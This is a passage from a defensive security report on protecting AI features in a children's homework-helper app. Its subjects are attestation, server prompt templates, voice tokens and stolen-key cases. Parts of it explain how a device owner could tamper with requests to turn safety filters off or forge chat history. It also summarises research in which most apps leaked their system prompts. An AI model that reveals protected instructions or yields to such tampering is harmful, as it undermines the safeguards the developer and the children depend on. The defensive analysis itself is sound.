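Like short-lived access tokens, replay protection is less effective against the phone's owner, who can keep getting new tokens from the genuine app. It still makes large-scale misuse more work, because each request needs a new token, and the extra token requests can be a warning sign. Play Integrity can optionally report how often an app has requested evidence on a device in the past hour, using four levels, the highest of which starts above 50 requests. A child who used all 20 questions in an hour, with one check per question, would reach only the second level.

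#### Delay and fees

Session tokens cause little delay. Google's *Use App Check to secure Navigation SDK for Android* explains that the app stores the token and replaces it in the background, so users usually notice a delay only if they open the app without a valid one. With replay protection, the app must get a token for each question. Firebase warns that this adds some delay but doesn't give a figure. A slight delay is probably acceptable in a homework helper, where the child already waits for the model to write an answer.

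Fees and quotas may matter more. Play Integrity allows 10,000 calls a day at its standard level, but developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more. reCAPTCHA Enterprise gives 10,000 free assessments a month and charges for the rest. Apple sets its own limits for App Attest and DeviceCheck.

If 500 children each ask 20 questions a day, the homework helper handles 10,000 questions. With replay protection, and assuming one check per token, an Android version would use its whole daily Play Integrity quota. A web version would use a month's free reCAPTCHA assessments on the first day, and the developer would have to pay for 290,000 assessments over 30 days.

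With session tokens, a child who uses the app for one short sitting a day needs only about one token a day. The Android version would make about 500 calls a day. The web version would need 15,000 assessments a month, and the developer would pay for 5,000 of them. Replay protection could therefore cost more than the misuse it prevents, particularly for the web version, unless each answer is expensive.

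Replay protection also depends on users updating the app. If the developer enforces it too soon, the gateway blocks everyone whose version doesn't request limited-use tokens. Firebase suggests watching how many requests arrive with reused tokens before enforcing replay protection.

### How the defaults changed in 2026

Without App Check, a Firebase AI Logic gateway has much the same weakness as an open proxy. For a long time, developers had to turn App Check on themselves. Even after they added the App Check library to an app, Firebase accepted requests without valid tokens until they switched on enforcement in the console.

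In early July 2026, Firebase began enforcing App Check automatically for developers who set up AI Logic through its guided process. At first, this didn't affect projects that already used AI Logic. However, Firebase now requires a valid App Check token for all requests to certain commonly abused models, including those from existing projects.

Firebase also deactivated AI Logic in projects that hadn't used it recently and whose requests had no valid token. An abandoned prototype is a good target for a thief because its owner may not be watching the bill. Owners of deactivated projects can use AI Logic again by setting up App Check.

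Google AI Studio lets people build apps by describing them. According to *Google AI Studio Now Wires App Check Into Android Gemini Apps* (2026), from Firerun, a news site for app builders, Firebase announced in its release notes of 26 October that people who use AI Studio to make an Android app with generative AI no longer have to set up AI Logic or App Check by hand. Firerun points out that these developers may not know what App Check is. It still advises them to confirm before release that enforcement is on.

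The apps AI Studio generates use reCAPTCHA Enterprise when they are released on Google Play. This gives weaker evidence that a request comes from the genuine app than Play Integrity, which can confirm that the app matches the version in the store. But it is far better than no check, and an inexperienced developer might otherwise have released the app without one.

On 2 November, Firebase enforced App Check for AI Logic in all projects. This could break apps already in use, because the gateway rejects requests from versions without App Check. A few days earlier, according to Releasebot's *Firebase Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Firebase had started letting developers postpone enforcement.

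Developers can still postpone App Check enforcement or switch it off until 21 January 2027. Firebase will then enforce it again and remove the option to turn it off. Anyone still using an old version of the homework helper that lacks App Check would lose its AI feature that day.

Replay protection is optional, and Firebase's basic setup instructions tell developers to leave it off at first. Even its monitoring mode, which measures reused tokens, can cause errors. Once monitoring is on, Firebase no longer counts session tokens as valid when checking whether to allow use of a commonly abused model or reactivate an inactive project.

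#### Debug tokens

Developers often test an app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. App Check would normally reject requests from an emulator, so Firebase offers debug tokens. A debug token is a string that the developer registers in the Firebase console and that App Check accepts in place of evidence from an attestation service.

A debug token has to stay secret. If the homework helper's developer left one in the released app, a stranger could copy it and use it to pass App Check from another program. This would be similar to publishing an API key, although the stranger's requests would still have to go through the gateway and its limits.

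The opposite mistake locks out real users. If a developer enforces App Check with only debug tokens set up, the app will work on the developer's own computer, but the public's requests will fail until the developer adds a service such as App Attest or Play Integrity.

### What a valid token doesn't show

A valid App Check token is evidence that a genuine app or an untampered device obtained it or, with reCAPTCHA Enterprise, that an interaction looked legitimate. It isn't evidence that the user is honest. A teenager can install the real homework helper on an ordinary phone and try to ask more than the 20 questions allowed. App Check would accept every request, because neither the app nor the phone has been tampered with. The developer still needs a server to enforce the limit.

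The token also doesn't show that the text is harmless. The app usually gets its session token before the child starts typing, so it sends the same token with a question about fractions as with a jailbreak prompt. Only the content filters, the model's training and any moderation on the server can stop harmful text.

The token also doesn't prove that the safety settings are the ones the developer chose. An unmodified app on an untampered phone will normally send the developer's settings, so App Check makes altered requests less likely. But a session token works with many different requests, so it can't be tied to the content of any of them. If someone takes a token from the genuine app and attaches it to a request that turns the filters off and selects an expensive model, the gateway receives a valid token with the wrong settings. The developer can prevent this by setting them outside the app,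 for example in a proxy or a server prompt template.

App Attest's signatures would make changes like these easier to detect if the developer ran a server that checked them, because each signature covers the request itself. Changing the filter threshold after the app had signed the request would invalidate the signature. Setting the threshold on that server would still be simpler.

Attackers can also defeat attestation itself. Apple acknowledges this for devices with a modified operating system, and Google implies it when it describes withdrawing verdicts because of compromised keys.

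For the homework helper, App Check is most useful against strangers who call the gateway from their own programs at the developer's expense. It protects the filter settings less well, and offers almost no protection against a determined child with the real app.

### People with unofficial operating systems

Attestation can block people who have done nothing wrong. Some Android users lawfully replace the manufacturer's operating system, perhaps for better privacy or to keep an old phone working. According to Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, Play Integrity needs Google's app store and background services on the device, which some unofficial systems leave out. On Android 13 or later, the device integrity verdict also requires a certified operating system from the manufacturer, so an unofficial system fails even if it is secure and up to date. The verdict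 does not require certified phones to have a recent security update.

Requiring the strong verdict screens out devices without recent security updates, but it also excludes more people. In May 2025, when Google began requiring a security update within the past year for this verdict, it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%. The homework helper's developer would have good reason to avoid this level, since many children use their parents' old phones.

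Google replies that Play Integrity only supplies verdicts, and that developers decide whether to block anyone. It suggests that a developer could ask users of less trusted devices for additional verification instead of refusing them. Apple similarly recommends that developers allow limited access, with closer monitoring, when an App Attest check fails.

This works well for developers who run their own servers, but less well with App Check, where the gateway only accepts or rejects each request. After January, developers who use Firebase AI Logic won't be able to turn enforcement off for these users. They can still build their own check or choose a different attestation service, such as reCAPTCHA Enterprise, which might accept some phones that Play Integrity would not.

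A developer could base this check on Android's key attestation, which gives an app hardware-backed evidence about the state of the device. Germany's federal interior ministry (BMI) notes in its guidelines for the country's digital identity wallet that this method could support Android systems without Google Play services. The developer would have to decide which systems to trust and maintain the code that checks them, which is a lot of work for a small team.

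How strict the check should be depends on what the app protects. The German guidelines call for the strong verdict on Android 13 and later, which makes sense for a wallet that holds people's official identity. If a homework helper accepts weaker evidence, the main risk is a higher bill. The developer can limit that with server-side quotas, without excluding children because of their phones.

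## Keeping prompts, filters and limits on the server

App Check can't confirm that the filter threshold in a request is the one the homework helper's developer chose. To avoid relying on the phone, the developer can have a server supply the threshold, system prompt, model name and maximum answer length.

Firebase's server prompt templates let developers do this without running a server. Developers who run their own server can enforce more, including the limit of 20 questions a day. For live voice features, where the phone often connects straight to the provider, developers can put some settings into a short-lived token instead.

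### Remote changes and remote enforcement

Firebase recommends in its launch checklist using either Remote Config or server prompt templates to control an app's AI settings "in the cloud (server-side)". Both let the developer change a setting without an app update, but only a template enforces it, because Remote Config relies on the app to apply the value.

Suppose the homework helper's developer learns that the filters are letting bullying through and tightens them from "block some" to "block most". Either method protects the children who use the app as intended. But a change in Remote Config doesn't affect a teenager whose altered copy of the app sets the filters to "off", because that copy ignores the change.

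Remote Config is still useful for settings that nobody gains by changing. Firebase suggests using it to store a minimum version number. The app compares this number with its own version and, if the app is older, asks or forces the user to update. Because the check runs in the app, it works only for users who don't tamper with it, and only in versions that already include it.

### How a server prompt template works

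Firebase introduced templates in December 2025 with Firebase's *Secure your prompts and iterate faster with server prompt templates*. The developer writes the template in Firebase's console, and each request then goes through these steps:

1. The app sends the template's name and the values to fill in, such as the child's question.
2. Firebase's server checks the values against rules in the template, such as a maximum length.
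3. The server inserts the values into the stored prompt and adds the model name and other settings.
4. The server sends the finished request to Gemini and returns the answer to the app.

A template can hold every setting that the homework helper used to send from the phone. The examples in Firebase's format guide include safety thresholds, a maximum answer length and system instructions. But they set thresholds for only one or two categories of harm, and Google leaves the others off by default. The homework helper's template should set thresholds for all four categories.

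Input rules can limit the length of text, the range of a number or the choice of values from a list. Every field that ends up in the prompt needs its own limit. Firebase's launch example is a storyteller that accepts a topic of 2 to 40 characters and a story length of 1 to 200 words. It doesn't limit the length of the language field, so an altered app could send a long passage there.

The 200-word limit also doesn't guarantee that answers stay within 200 words. The server rejects a request for 300 words, but the number it accepts goes into the prompt as an instruction, which the model may not follow. A maximum answer length in the template's settings is more reliable because it applies whether or not the model follows the instruction.

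Firebase's security checklist tells developers to validate input "on the client" before passing it to a template. Dishonest users can bypass that check, so the rules in the template have to enforce valid input.

#### Values that still come from the phone

At first, templates handled only single requests. In April 2026, Firebase added chat and function calling, which lets the model call a function in the app and use the result. Both features require the phone to supply more input.

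In a chat, the system prompt and settings stay on the server, but Firebase's code library on the phone stores the earlier turns and sends them with each message. The phone's owner could alter those turns, including the model's replies. Firebase doesn't describe checking the turns against an original copy. Its guides explain how to limit the length of input values but not the length of the history, so limiting the child's question may not limit the total text that reaches the model.

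With function calling, the template describes each function, while the app runs it and reports the result. One of Firebase's example functions takes a photo, which has to happen on the phone, and a false result does little harm. If the homework helper had a function that checked whether a child had paid for extra questions, the phone's owner could make it report a payment that was never made. A function like that needs to run on a server.

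The app also chooses the template by name. Firebase recommends putting a version number in each name and using Remote Config to move the app from one version to the next. Old versions remain available until the developer deletes them, so someone who learned the name of an early test template with loose filters could probably use it.

The app also chooses which of Google's two Gemini services runs the template, according to Firebase's introductory guide, and the two services have different filters. For example, the Model Armor minimum applies on the Agent Platform, so a request sent through the Developer API might avoid it. The homework helper's developer should turn on only one of the two services in the project.

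### Refusing requests without a template

Adopting templates doesn't by itself stop callers from sending their own settings. The Firebase AI Logic gateway still accepts ordinary requests, in which the caller writes the prompt and chooses the model and filters. Even if the homework helper's new version uses a template, the phone's owner can send the kind of request the old version sent.

Template-only mode closes this route. Firebase's *Enforce template-only mode* describes it as a project-wide switch that makes the gateway block any request for an answer that doesn't use a template. It applies to both of Google's Gemini services and to every app in the project. If the developer has a diary app in the same project that still writes its own prompts, turning on the mode stops the diary's AI feature from working.

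The mode covers only Firebase AI Logic, so it doesn't affect requests that reach Gemini by another route, such as those made with an exposed Gemini key from the same project. A developer who reused the app's Firebase key for Gemini would therefore leave a way around every template. The mode also allows requests that only count the tokens in a text, the units in which providers measure length. This is a small gap, since these requests don't produce an answer.

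As soon as the developer turns the mode on, AI features fail in older versions of the app that don't use templates. Firebase advises waiting until all active copies have been updated, but the gateway accepts untemplated requests in the meantime. A new app can avoid this problem by using templates from its first release.

The mode also blocks features that templates don't support. As of September 2026, these included Gemini's live voice service, running a model partly on the phone, and restricting an answer to a fixed list of options. A homework helper whose voice feature runs on Firebase AI Logic would have to drop the feature, leave the mode off, or move it to a separate project.

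After turning the mode on, the developer can count blocked requests in Firebase's monitoring page. A high count could mean that many people still use old versions of the app or that someone is sending their own prompts. The monitoring records don't yet include the template's name, which makes misuse of a particular template harder to spot.

A wrong threshold in a template also affects, within minutes, every child using the app. Firebase lets developers lock a template against accidental edits, but anyone on the team with the right permissions can unlock it.

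### Limits that templates don't cover

A template can't enforce the homework helper's limit of 20 questions a day. According to Firebase, templates can't read the project's database, so they can't look up how many questions a child has asked. The gateway's limit is per minute and the same for everyone.

Developers can require sign-in with Firebase's authenticated-users mode, which is also available as a project-wide switch. The gateway then rejects requests from anyone who hasn't signed in through Firebase's sign-in service. Anonymous accounts and accounts with unverified email addresses count as signed in. Firebase warns that these are weak protection for something that costs money and recommends enforcing App Check as well.

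Templates also can't run the developer's own check on an answer. The gateway returns whatever passes Gemini's filters at the stored thresholds. If the developer wants a second model to confirm that an answer is about schoolwork before the child sees it, the request has to go through a server that runs the developer's code.

### The developer's own server

Firebase's *Securing a retail AI endpoint from abuse for virtual try on* (2025) describes such a server for a clothing shop that lets shoppers generate pictures of themselves in an outfit. The server checks the shopper's sign-in and a single-use App Check token, and limits each shopper to five new pictures an hour.

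The app sends only a product code, which the server uses to look up the product's photo and prompt. The server then adds the profile picture the shopper has already uploaded. An altered app can't substitute a different prompt because the server accepts only a product code. The shopper still controls the profile picture, so this design doesn't entirely exclude unsuitable images.

The shop also saves money by storing each picture. If a shopper asks for the same outfit again, the server returns the saved copy without calling the model or counting the request toward the limit of five.

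#### Rebuilding the homework helper

The homework helper can't work from a product code, because children need to ask questions in their own words. Its server can still refuse everything else from the phone. A typical request would go like this:

1. The app sends the child's question, an access token and an App Check token. The server discards any system prompt, model name or threshold that arrives with them.
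2. The server verifies both tokens and reads the child's account identifier from the access token.
3. The server rejects the question if it is over 500 characters.
4. The server looks up the child's count for the day. If the count has reached 20, the server refuses, and otherwise it adds one.
5. The server builds the request to Gemini with the stored system prompt, the Flash-Lite model, "block most" in all four categories and a maximum answer length. It adds the earlier turns from its own records.
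6. The server checks the answer and returns it to the app.

The phone's owner can no longer change the strict filters or the cheap model. The daily count is also protected, as long as a child can't get a new one by creating another account. Firebase suggests accepting only users with a verified email address, which makes extra accounts harder to create. In a children's app, the address would probably have to be a parent's.

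The schoolwork rule is now harder to bypass. Nobody can delete the system prompt, and nobody can rewrite earlier turns because the server keeps its own record of the conversation. The child can still try to talk the model out of the rule, but the check in step 6 may catch an answer that has nothing to do with school.

Firebase's shop example has no equivalent of step 6. It also sets no safety thresholds, which for its model probably means the adjustable filters are off. A developer who copies the sample gets good control over who can call the model and what they can ask, but has to add protection against harmful answers.

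A server that checks complete answers also makes the child wait longer before seeing anything. Many chat apps display an answer while the model is still writing it, but this server has to hold the answer back until the model finishes.

A developer should change two details of the sample. The sample reads a shopper's count and records the new request in separate steps, so several requests that arrive together could all pass before the count goes up. The homework helper's server should do both in a single database operation. The sample also logs the details of each incoming request on the server, including the user's access token. This helps with debugging, but anyone who can read the log could use the token until it expires.

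### Short-lived tokens for voice features

Live voice features are harder to run through a server because each extra stop adds delay. Google and OpenAI therefore let the app connect directly to their models with a short-lived token. In the setup described in Google's *Ephemeral tokens*, the app signs in to the developer's server, which requests a token from Google and passes it back. The app then sends the child's voice straight to Gemini.

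The developer's long-lived key stays on the server, and the app receives a short-lived token instead. Google acknowledges that someone can copy a token out of an app, just as they could a key, but the token soon expires and works only with Gemini's live service. The developer still needs a server to issue tokens, and if that server gives one to anybody who asks, the short lifetime gives little protection.

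A token limits how long someone can use the service. Whether it also limits what they can do depends on the provider.

| Token | What the developer can fix | What the app can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with no settings attached | Nothing in the session's setup | The whole setup |
| Gemini, with the whole setup locked | The model, system prompt, tools, answer length and other setup fields | Nothing in the setup |
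| Gemini, with chosen fields locked | The chosen fields | The remaining fields |
| OpenAI | None of the attached settings | All the attached settings |

The Gemini rows come from Google's *Live API* reference. When the developer locks the whole setup, Google ignores the setup that the app sends, so the developer has to include the system prompt in the token. When the developer locks only some fields, the token's values replace the app's in those fields.

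OpenAI calls its tokens client secrets. A developer can attach a default model, instructions and answer limit to one, but unlike the settings in a locked Gemini token, these defaults "can also be overridden by the client connection", according to OpenAI's *Create client secret*. OpenAI's reference describes no way to lock them, so a phone's owner could replace the schoolwork instruction or choose a more expensive voice model. To enforce the settings, the developer would have to route the conversation through a server, which is slower than a direct connection.

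Google's reference lists no safety settings in the live service's setup. If the list is complete, a voice version of the homework helper would have no safety setting for the developer to set to "block most" or for the phone's owner to loosen. The developer would have to rely on the system prompt, the model's training and whatever filtering Google applies by default.

Even with a fully locked token, an altered app could invent earlier turns in the conversation, because Google adds any text the app supplies to the history and uses it as part of the prompt. An altered app could do the same with a chat template.

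#### Limiting voice sessions

The homework helper's server can count the tokens it issues but not the questions, which go directly to the provider. By default, a Gemini token can start one session, must be used within a minute, and works for 30 minutes. A child could ask far more than 20 questions in that time. The developer could replace the daily limit with one ten-minute session a day, which Google's settings allow.

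OpenAI's tokens are less restrictive. They last ten minutes by default, and the developer can set a lifetime from ten seconds to two hours. One token can start several sessions before it expires, and a session can continue after the token expires. Issuing one token a day therefore doesn't limit a child to one conversation.

The server also can't check answers before the child hears them, because the audio doesn't pass through it. For a children's app, this is probably a bigger drawback than the weaker count.

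### What each arrangement can enforce

The table shows which of the homework helper's limits would hold against someone who controls the phone. The Gemini column applies when the developer has locked the whole setup.

| Limit | Remote Config | Templates with template-only mode | Developer's own server | Gemini voice token | OpenAI voice token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Block most" filters | No | Yes | Yes | No such setting listed | No such setting listed |
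| System prompt stays in place | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choice of model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum answer length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 questions a day | No | No | Yes | Limits sessions instead | Limits tokens instead |
| Developer's check on each answer | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The entries for templates assume that the project contains no looser template that a caller could request by name. The entries for the developer's own server assume that the developer wrote each check correctly.

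### User text and leaked prompts

The user's words still reach the model under all of these arrangements. A template inserts the child's question into a larger prompt, and Firebase warns that templates with input values remain open to prompt injection, in which text from a user acts as an instruction to the model. A 500-character limit leaves less room for an injection but doesn't prevent one.

The homework helper could reduce its free text by having children pick a subject and school year from lists, and the server could reject any other value. Those two fields would then be safe, but the question would still be free text, and an attacker needs only one free-text field.

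A user can also persuade the model to reveal its instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works when a platform hides the prompt. The study tested 1,200 apps, 200 from each of six platforms where people build and publish AI apps, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. The researchers could only chat with the apps, as any user could.

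Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts, and the rate on every platform was between 81% and 93.5%. About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions to keep the prompt private.

The researchers could not directly confirm that a leaked text was the real system prompt. Where they could contact the developer, they asked. Otherwise, they sent the same query ten times and checked whether at least seven replies were consistent. Two researchers then reviewed those replies. This method screens out most randomly made-up prompts, but a model that consistently generated similar false instructions could still pass. The main results don't separate confirmed leaks from inferred ones, so the true leak rate may be somewhat lower.

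It is also higher than in the Android study, where Ibrahim and colleagues obtained 34 of 58 server-supplied prompts. The two groups used different queries on different kinds of apps, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more likely to reveal their prompts.

#### What the leaked prompts contained

Every leaked prompt revealed how its app worked, which could help a competitor copy it. About 5% of the leaking apps also exposed private documents or other background material, 3% exposed personal details of the developer, and 1.6% (roughly 17 apps) exposed access secrets such as API keys. The developer of one of these 17, a popular travel planner, had put a key for a mapping service in the prompt.

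An API key for a mapping service is inside the trust boundary when it is in a system prompt stored on the server, but the model can still reveal it in an answer. Server code can call the service itself without passing the key to the model.

A leak of the homework helper's prompt would matter little. The prompt tells the model to help with schoolwork and decline everything else, which is easy to guess. The most important limits, such as the filters and the daily count, work even if users know the prompt.

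#### Attempts to stop leaks

Yang and colleagues also tested seven defences on three small open models. They used another language model to score leakage (lower is better) and the usefulness of ordinary answers (higher is better), each from 1 to 10.

| Type of defence | Leakage score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt (four methods) | 5.3 to 7.1 | 6.0 to 7.6 |
| Detecting leaks in the output (one method) | 2.5 to 5.9 | 4.0 to 5.6 |
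| Replacing the prompt with learned numerical values (two methods) | 1.1 to 2.0 | 4.0 to 5.3 |

The defences that stopped most leaks also made the apps noticeably less useful. The models in this test were much weaker than current commercial ones, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how a new app would perform. The high leakage on the six commercial platforms is better evidence that wording alone doesn't prevent leaks.

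The researchers looked for the cause in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. They calculated the share of attention that went to the protective instruction:

share = attention to the instruction ÷ (attention to the instruction + attention to the attacker's query)

In successful attacks, this share tended to be lower, often from the first word of the reply. A small initial advantage for the attacker's query grew when the model converted its raw scores into weights. This is a correlation, but it fits the finding that protective instructions often fail.

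Yang and colleagues then trained a short sequence of numerical values to direct the model's attention back to the instruction. It stopped about as many leaks as the strongest earlier defences and kept answers over 33% more useful on average. But developers who use Gemini or an OpenAI model through an API can't apply it, because it requires access to the model's internals. The platforms could adopt it, but the homework helper's developer should write the prompt assuming that someone will read it.

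### The cost for small developers

Templates are the easiest of these protections to adopt. The developer moves the prompt and settings into a form in Firebase's console and changes the app to refer to the template by name, with no server to maintain.

Building a server takes far more work. Firebase's code for the clothing shop has more than 200 lines for a single button, and it doesn't check the finished pictures. The developer also has to set up sign-in, a database and hosting.

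Developers can also make mistakes when they run a server. In the iPhone study, about a quarter of the apps with a proxy had left it open to anyone. A developer who might forget to check access tokens could well be safer with a managed gateway, even though a well-built server would enforce more.

Templates, template-only mode and App Check are probably enough for a free homework helper that uses a cheap model. The developer loses the daily limit of 20 questions, but someone could exceed it without doing much damage because the developer can still control costs. The template caps the length of each question and answer, the gateway caps requests per minute, and Firebase offers budget alerts and spending caps for the whole project.

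A server is worth its cost if the developer sells extra questions, because only a server can enforce the daily limit that customers pay to exceed. It is also worth its cost if a bad answer could seriously harm a child, for instance in an app that invites children to talk about their problems. The developer of such an app needs to check answers before children see them, and should budget for the server before offering the feature.

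## Recorded abuse and who bears the cost

The published evidence doesn't show how often people attack apps like the homework helper, which its developer might want to know before paying for a server. Researchers have counted apps with weaknesses, and victims and companies have described individual attacks, but the two kinds of evidence rarely overlap.

Most of the large numbers describe opportunities for abuse. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, lists the CloudSEK, Quokka and Truffle Security totals as keys that someone could abuse. *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (2025) reports that 2,124 of 5,000 Google Play apps (42.5%) had secrets of many kinds in their code, including some AI keys. The researchers found these secrets with a language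 model and warn that attackers could do the same.

In recorded cases, attackers have spent a developer's money, produced harmful material under someone else's account, and obtained private data. One stolen key can lead to all three, but each harms different people.

### Bills from stolen Gemini keys

A software business that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini was charged $82,314.44 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The suspected thief generated large amounts of text and images. The article relies on a Reddit post by the victim.

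Truffle Security uses this case as an example of key theft from public web pages, but Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* reports that the developers were still trying to work out how their key had leaked. The case shows how quickly a thief can run up charges, but it isn't firm evidence about keys in client code.

Truffle Security also reports two claims it received directly. A small business owner in Canada emailed about a $10,000 bill, and a developer in the company's online chat group claimed that an attacker had run up $1 million. The larger claim is possible, since a thief spending $1,715 an hour would reach $1 million in about 24 days. But it rests on one message, and Truffle Security has a commercial interest in publicising such losses because it makes a scanner for leaked secrets.

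Two posts on Google's developer forum are more relevant to client code, because the owners traced their losses to keys in a web page's code. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026) reports about $6,000 in charges within roughly 40 minutes on 28 April. That is about $9,000 an hour, roughly five times the rate in the $82,000 case. The project, a small prototype built with the website build tool Vite, had been idle since November 2025.

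In *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, the owner of a small personal app describes a similar theft that month. None of the traffic went through the app, so a daily question limit inside it would have made no difference.

The victims reported these bills themselves, often while asking for a refund, so they have a reason to play down their own mistakes. They have less reason to invent the amounts, because Google can check those against its records.

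The Android developer who overlooked the warning from Ibrahim and colleagues also lost money to an attack. The developer could do little to investigate, but sent the researchers logs of the attacks and asked for help with a fix.

This case is better documented than the bills because outsiders saw the logs and had already found that the app was vulnerable. The paper doesn't give the amount lost or confirm that the attacker used the weakness the researchers had reported.

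The largest bills are in line with an older estimate. In 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that attackers had obtained AI credentials through a flaw in a web application framework, and estimated that one victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. The $82,000 bill averages about $41,000 a day. Many apps would probably lose much less. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier study that put the loss from unrestricted access to one app's model at $259.20 a day.

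### Criminals searching Android apps

Criminals also search apps for secrets on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who downloaded 1.8 million different Android packages from several sources and searched them, about seven times as many apps as Quokka examined. Anthropic suspects the operator is linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to 10 September.

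The same operator also collected credentials for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this person began with either the app secrets or the GitHub credentials. Anthropic doesn't separate the two sources or report how many packages contained a working secret. Its findings show that criminals look for secrets in apps, but not how likely a thief is to find and use any particular one.

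Anthropic had first-hand records of this activity because the criminals were using its Claude models, but outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also notes that it selected the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* describes a separate study by Cybernews, a technology news site, that also started with 1.8 million apps, taken from Google Play. The researchers examined the 38,630 that advertised AI features and found at least one secret in the code of 72% of them. Most of the leaked credentials were for Google Cloud services, so many may have been ordinary Maps or Firebase keys.

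Cybernews also found hundreds of Firebase databases with clear signs that automated attackers had already got in. The attackers had reached the apps' stored data, but not necessarily their AI models.

### Resold access and harmful images

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is probably the clearest public case of people using stolen access to make harmful material. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate illicit content. The company found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

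In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued orders that let the company seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It says two other members are in the United States but withholds their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

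Microsoft describes a business with three roles. Some members wrote tools for misusing AI services, and others adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels. The customers used them to make images, many of which were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the complaint also alleges that misogynistic images were made.

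The size of the business is uncertain. Microsoft published an email to its lawyers that mentions a proxy with over 3,500 users. But the lawyers received several messages from suspected members trying to blame one another, so the figure is weak evidence.

A court case is generally better evidence than a forum post because Microsoft has to support its allegations before a judge. They are still allegations, and the orders Microsoft obtained are not a final verdict. Microsoft also left the images and prompts out of its filings to keep them from spreading, so outsiders can't assess them.

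In its announcement, Microsoft says the group "altered the capabilities" of the AI services but doesn't explain whether this meant changing customers' filter settings. Azure normally stores those settings in the customer's account, so the case isn't a clear example of someone loosening a filter inside an app.

Public cases of users tampering with safety settings are much rarer than cases of theft, perhaps partly because theft produces a bill that the victim notices and complains about. If a teenager turns off a homework helper's filters, the developer pays about the same as before, and the teenager has no reason to report it. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such tampering is rare.

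#### The market for stolen access

Illicit resale has continued since Microsoft's lawsuit. Anthropic reports that fraudulent resellers increasingly use stolen access, most commonly through keys that customers have exposed by mistake. Thieves search for these keys in mobile apps and websites, among other places. Resellers use up one key's allowance and then switch to another.

Buyers can also become victims. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, secretly passed the customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

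In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that attackers use this market. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) covers attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers' costs have fallen largely because they can combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency also warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected API in minutes. Martin does not report the size of the resale trade.

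The table compares the main cases by how directly they involve code on a user's device.

| Case | Main harm | Did the access come from an app or web page? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $82,314 Gemini bill | Money | Unknown | The victim's post |
| $6,000 and $2,200 Gemini bills | Money | Yes, from web page code | The victims' posts |
| Android app attacked after a warning | Money | The app was vulnerable, but the attacker's route is unknown | Logs that researchers received |
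| Search of 1.8 million Android packages | Exposed data | Partly, along with GitHub credentials | Anthropic's investigation |
| Storm-2139 | Harmful images | From public websites, but perhaps not from page code | Microsoft's court case |

### Who pays for stolen use

When a thief uses a stolen key, the provider charges the key's owner. Tech Newsday explains that cloud companies use a shared-responsibility model, in which the provider runs the infrastructure and the customer protects the keys and guards against misuse. The homework helper's developer would normally have to pay for the requests even if no child had made them.

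The developer could ask for a refund, but might not get one. When TechSpot published *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Google had not meaningfully resolved the Mexico-based team's case. The victims of the two web page leaks were more hopeful, because they had seen Google staff help others with similar problems on the forum.

In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a poster whose family runs a small tyre shop in Brazil asks Google to refund a $14,000 bill, arguing that Google AI Studio had extended an API key's permissions without clear consent. This argument is persuasive for keys that Google had told people to publish, but weaker for a key that a developer created for Gemini and then put in a web page against Google's advice.

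One of the Mexican developers argued that providers should stop or verify charges when usage becomes abnormal. Google can sometimes do this. Its automated systems suspended the idle prototype shortly after the $6,000 spike, but they evidently didn't stop the Mexican team's charges in time, even though the spending was nearly 7,000 times the usual rate.

A sudden rise can also be legitimate. If a television programme featured the homework helper, an automatic stop might cut off thousands of new users. Asking the developer to confirm the spending would be less disruptive, provided the developer answered quickly.

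#### Spending caps

A spending cap lets the developer decide in advance how much to risk. Suppose the homework helper usually costs $180 a month and its developer sets a cap of $500. A thief spending $1,715 an hour would use up the whole $500 in about 17 minutes. If the provider stopped requests as soon as the cap was reached, the bill for the month would be $500 instead of more than $82,000.

A spending cap works well only if the provider adds up charges quickly. In the Brazilian case, an automated warning arrived two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. At $1,715 an hour, a thief could spend about $3,400 in two hours and $17,000 in ten, so a cap that relied on this data could allow a large overspend. A budget alert gives even less protection because it only sends a message that someone has to act on.

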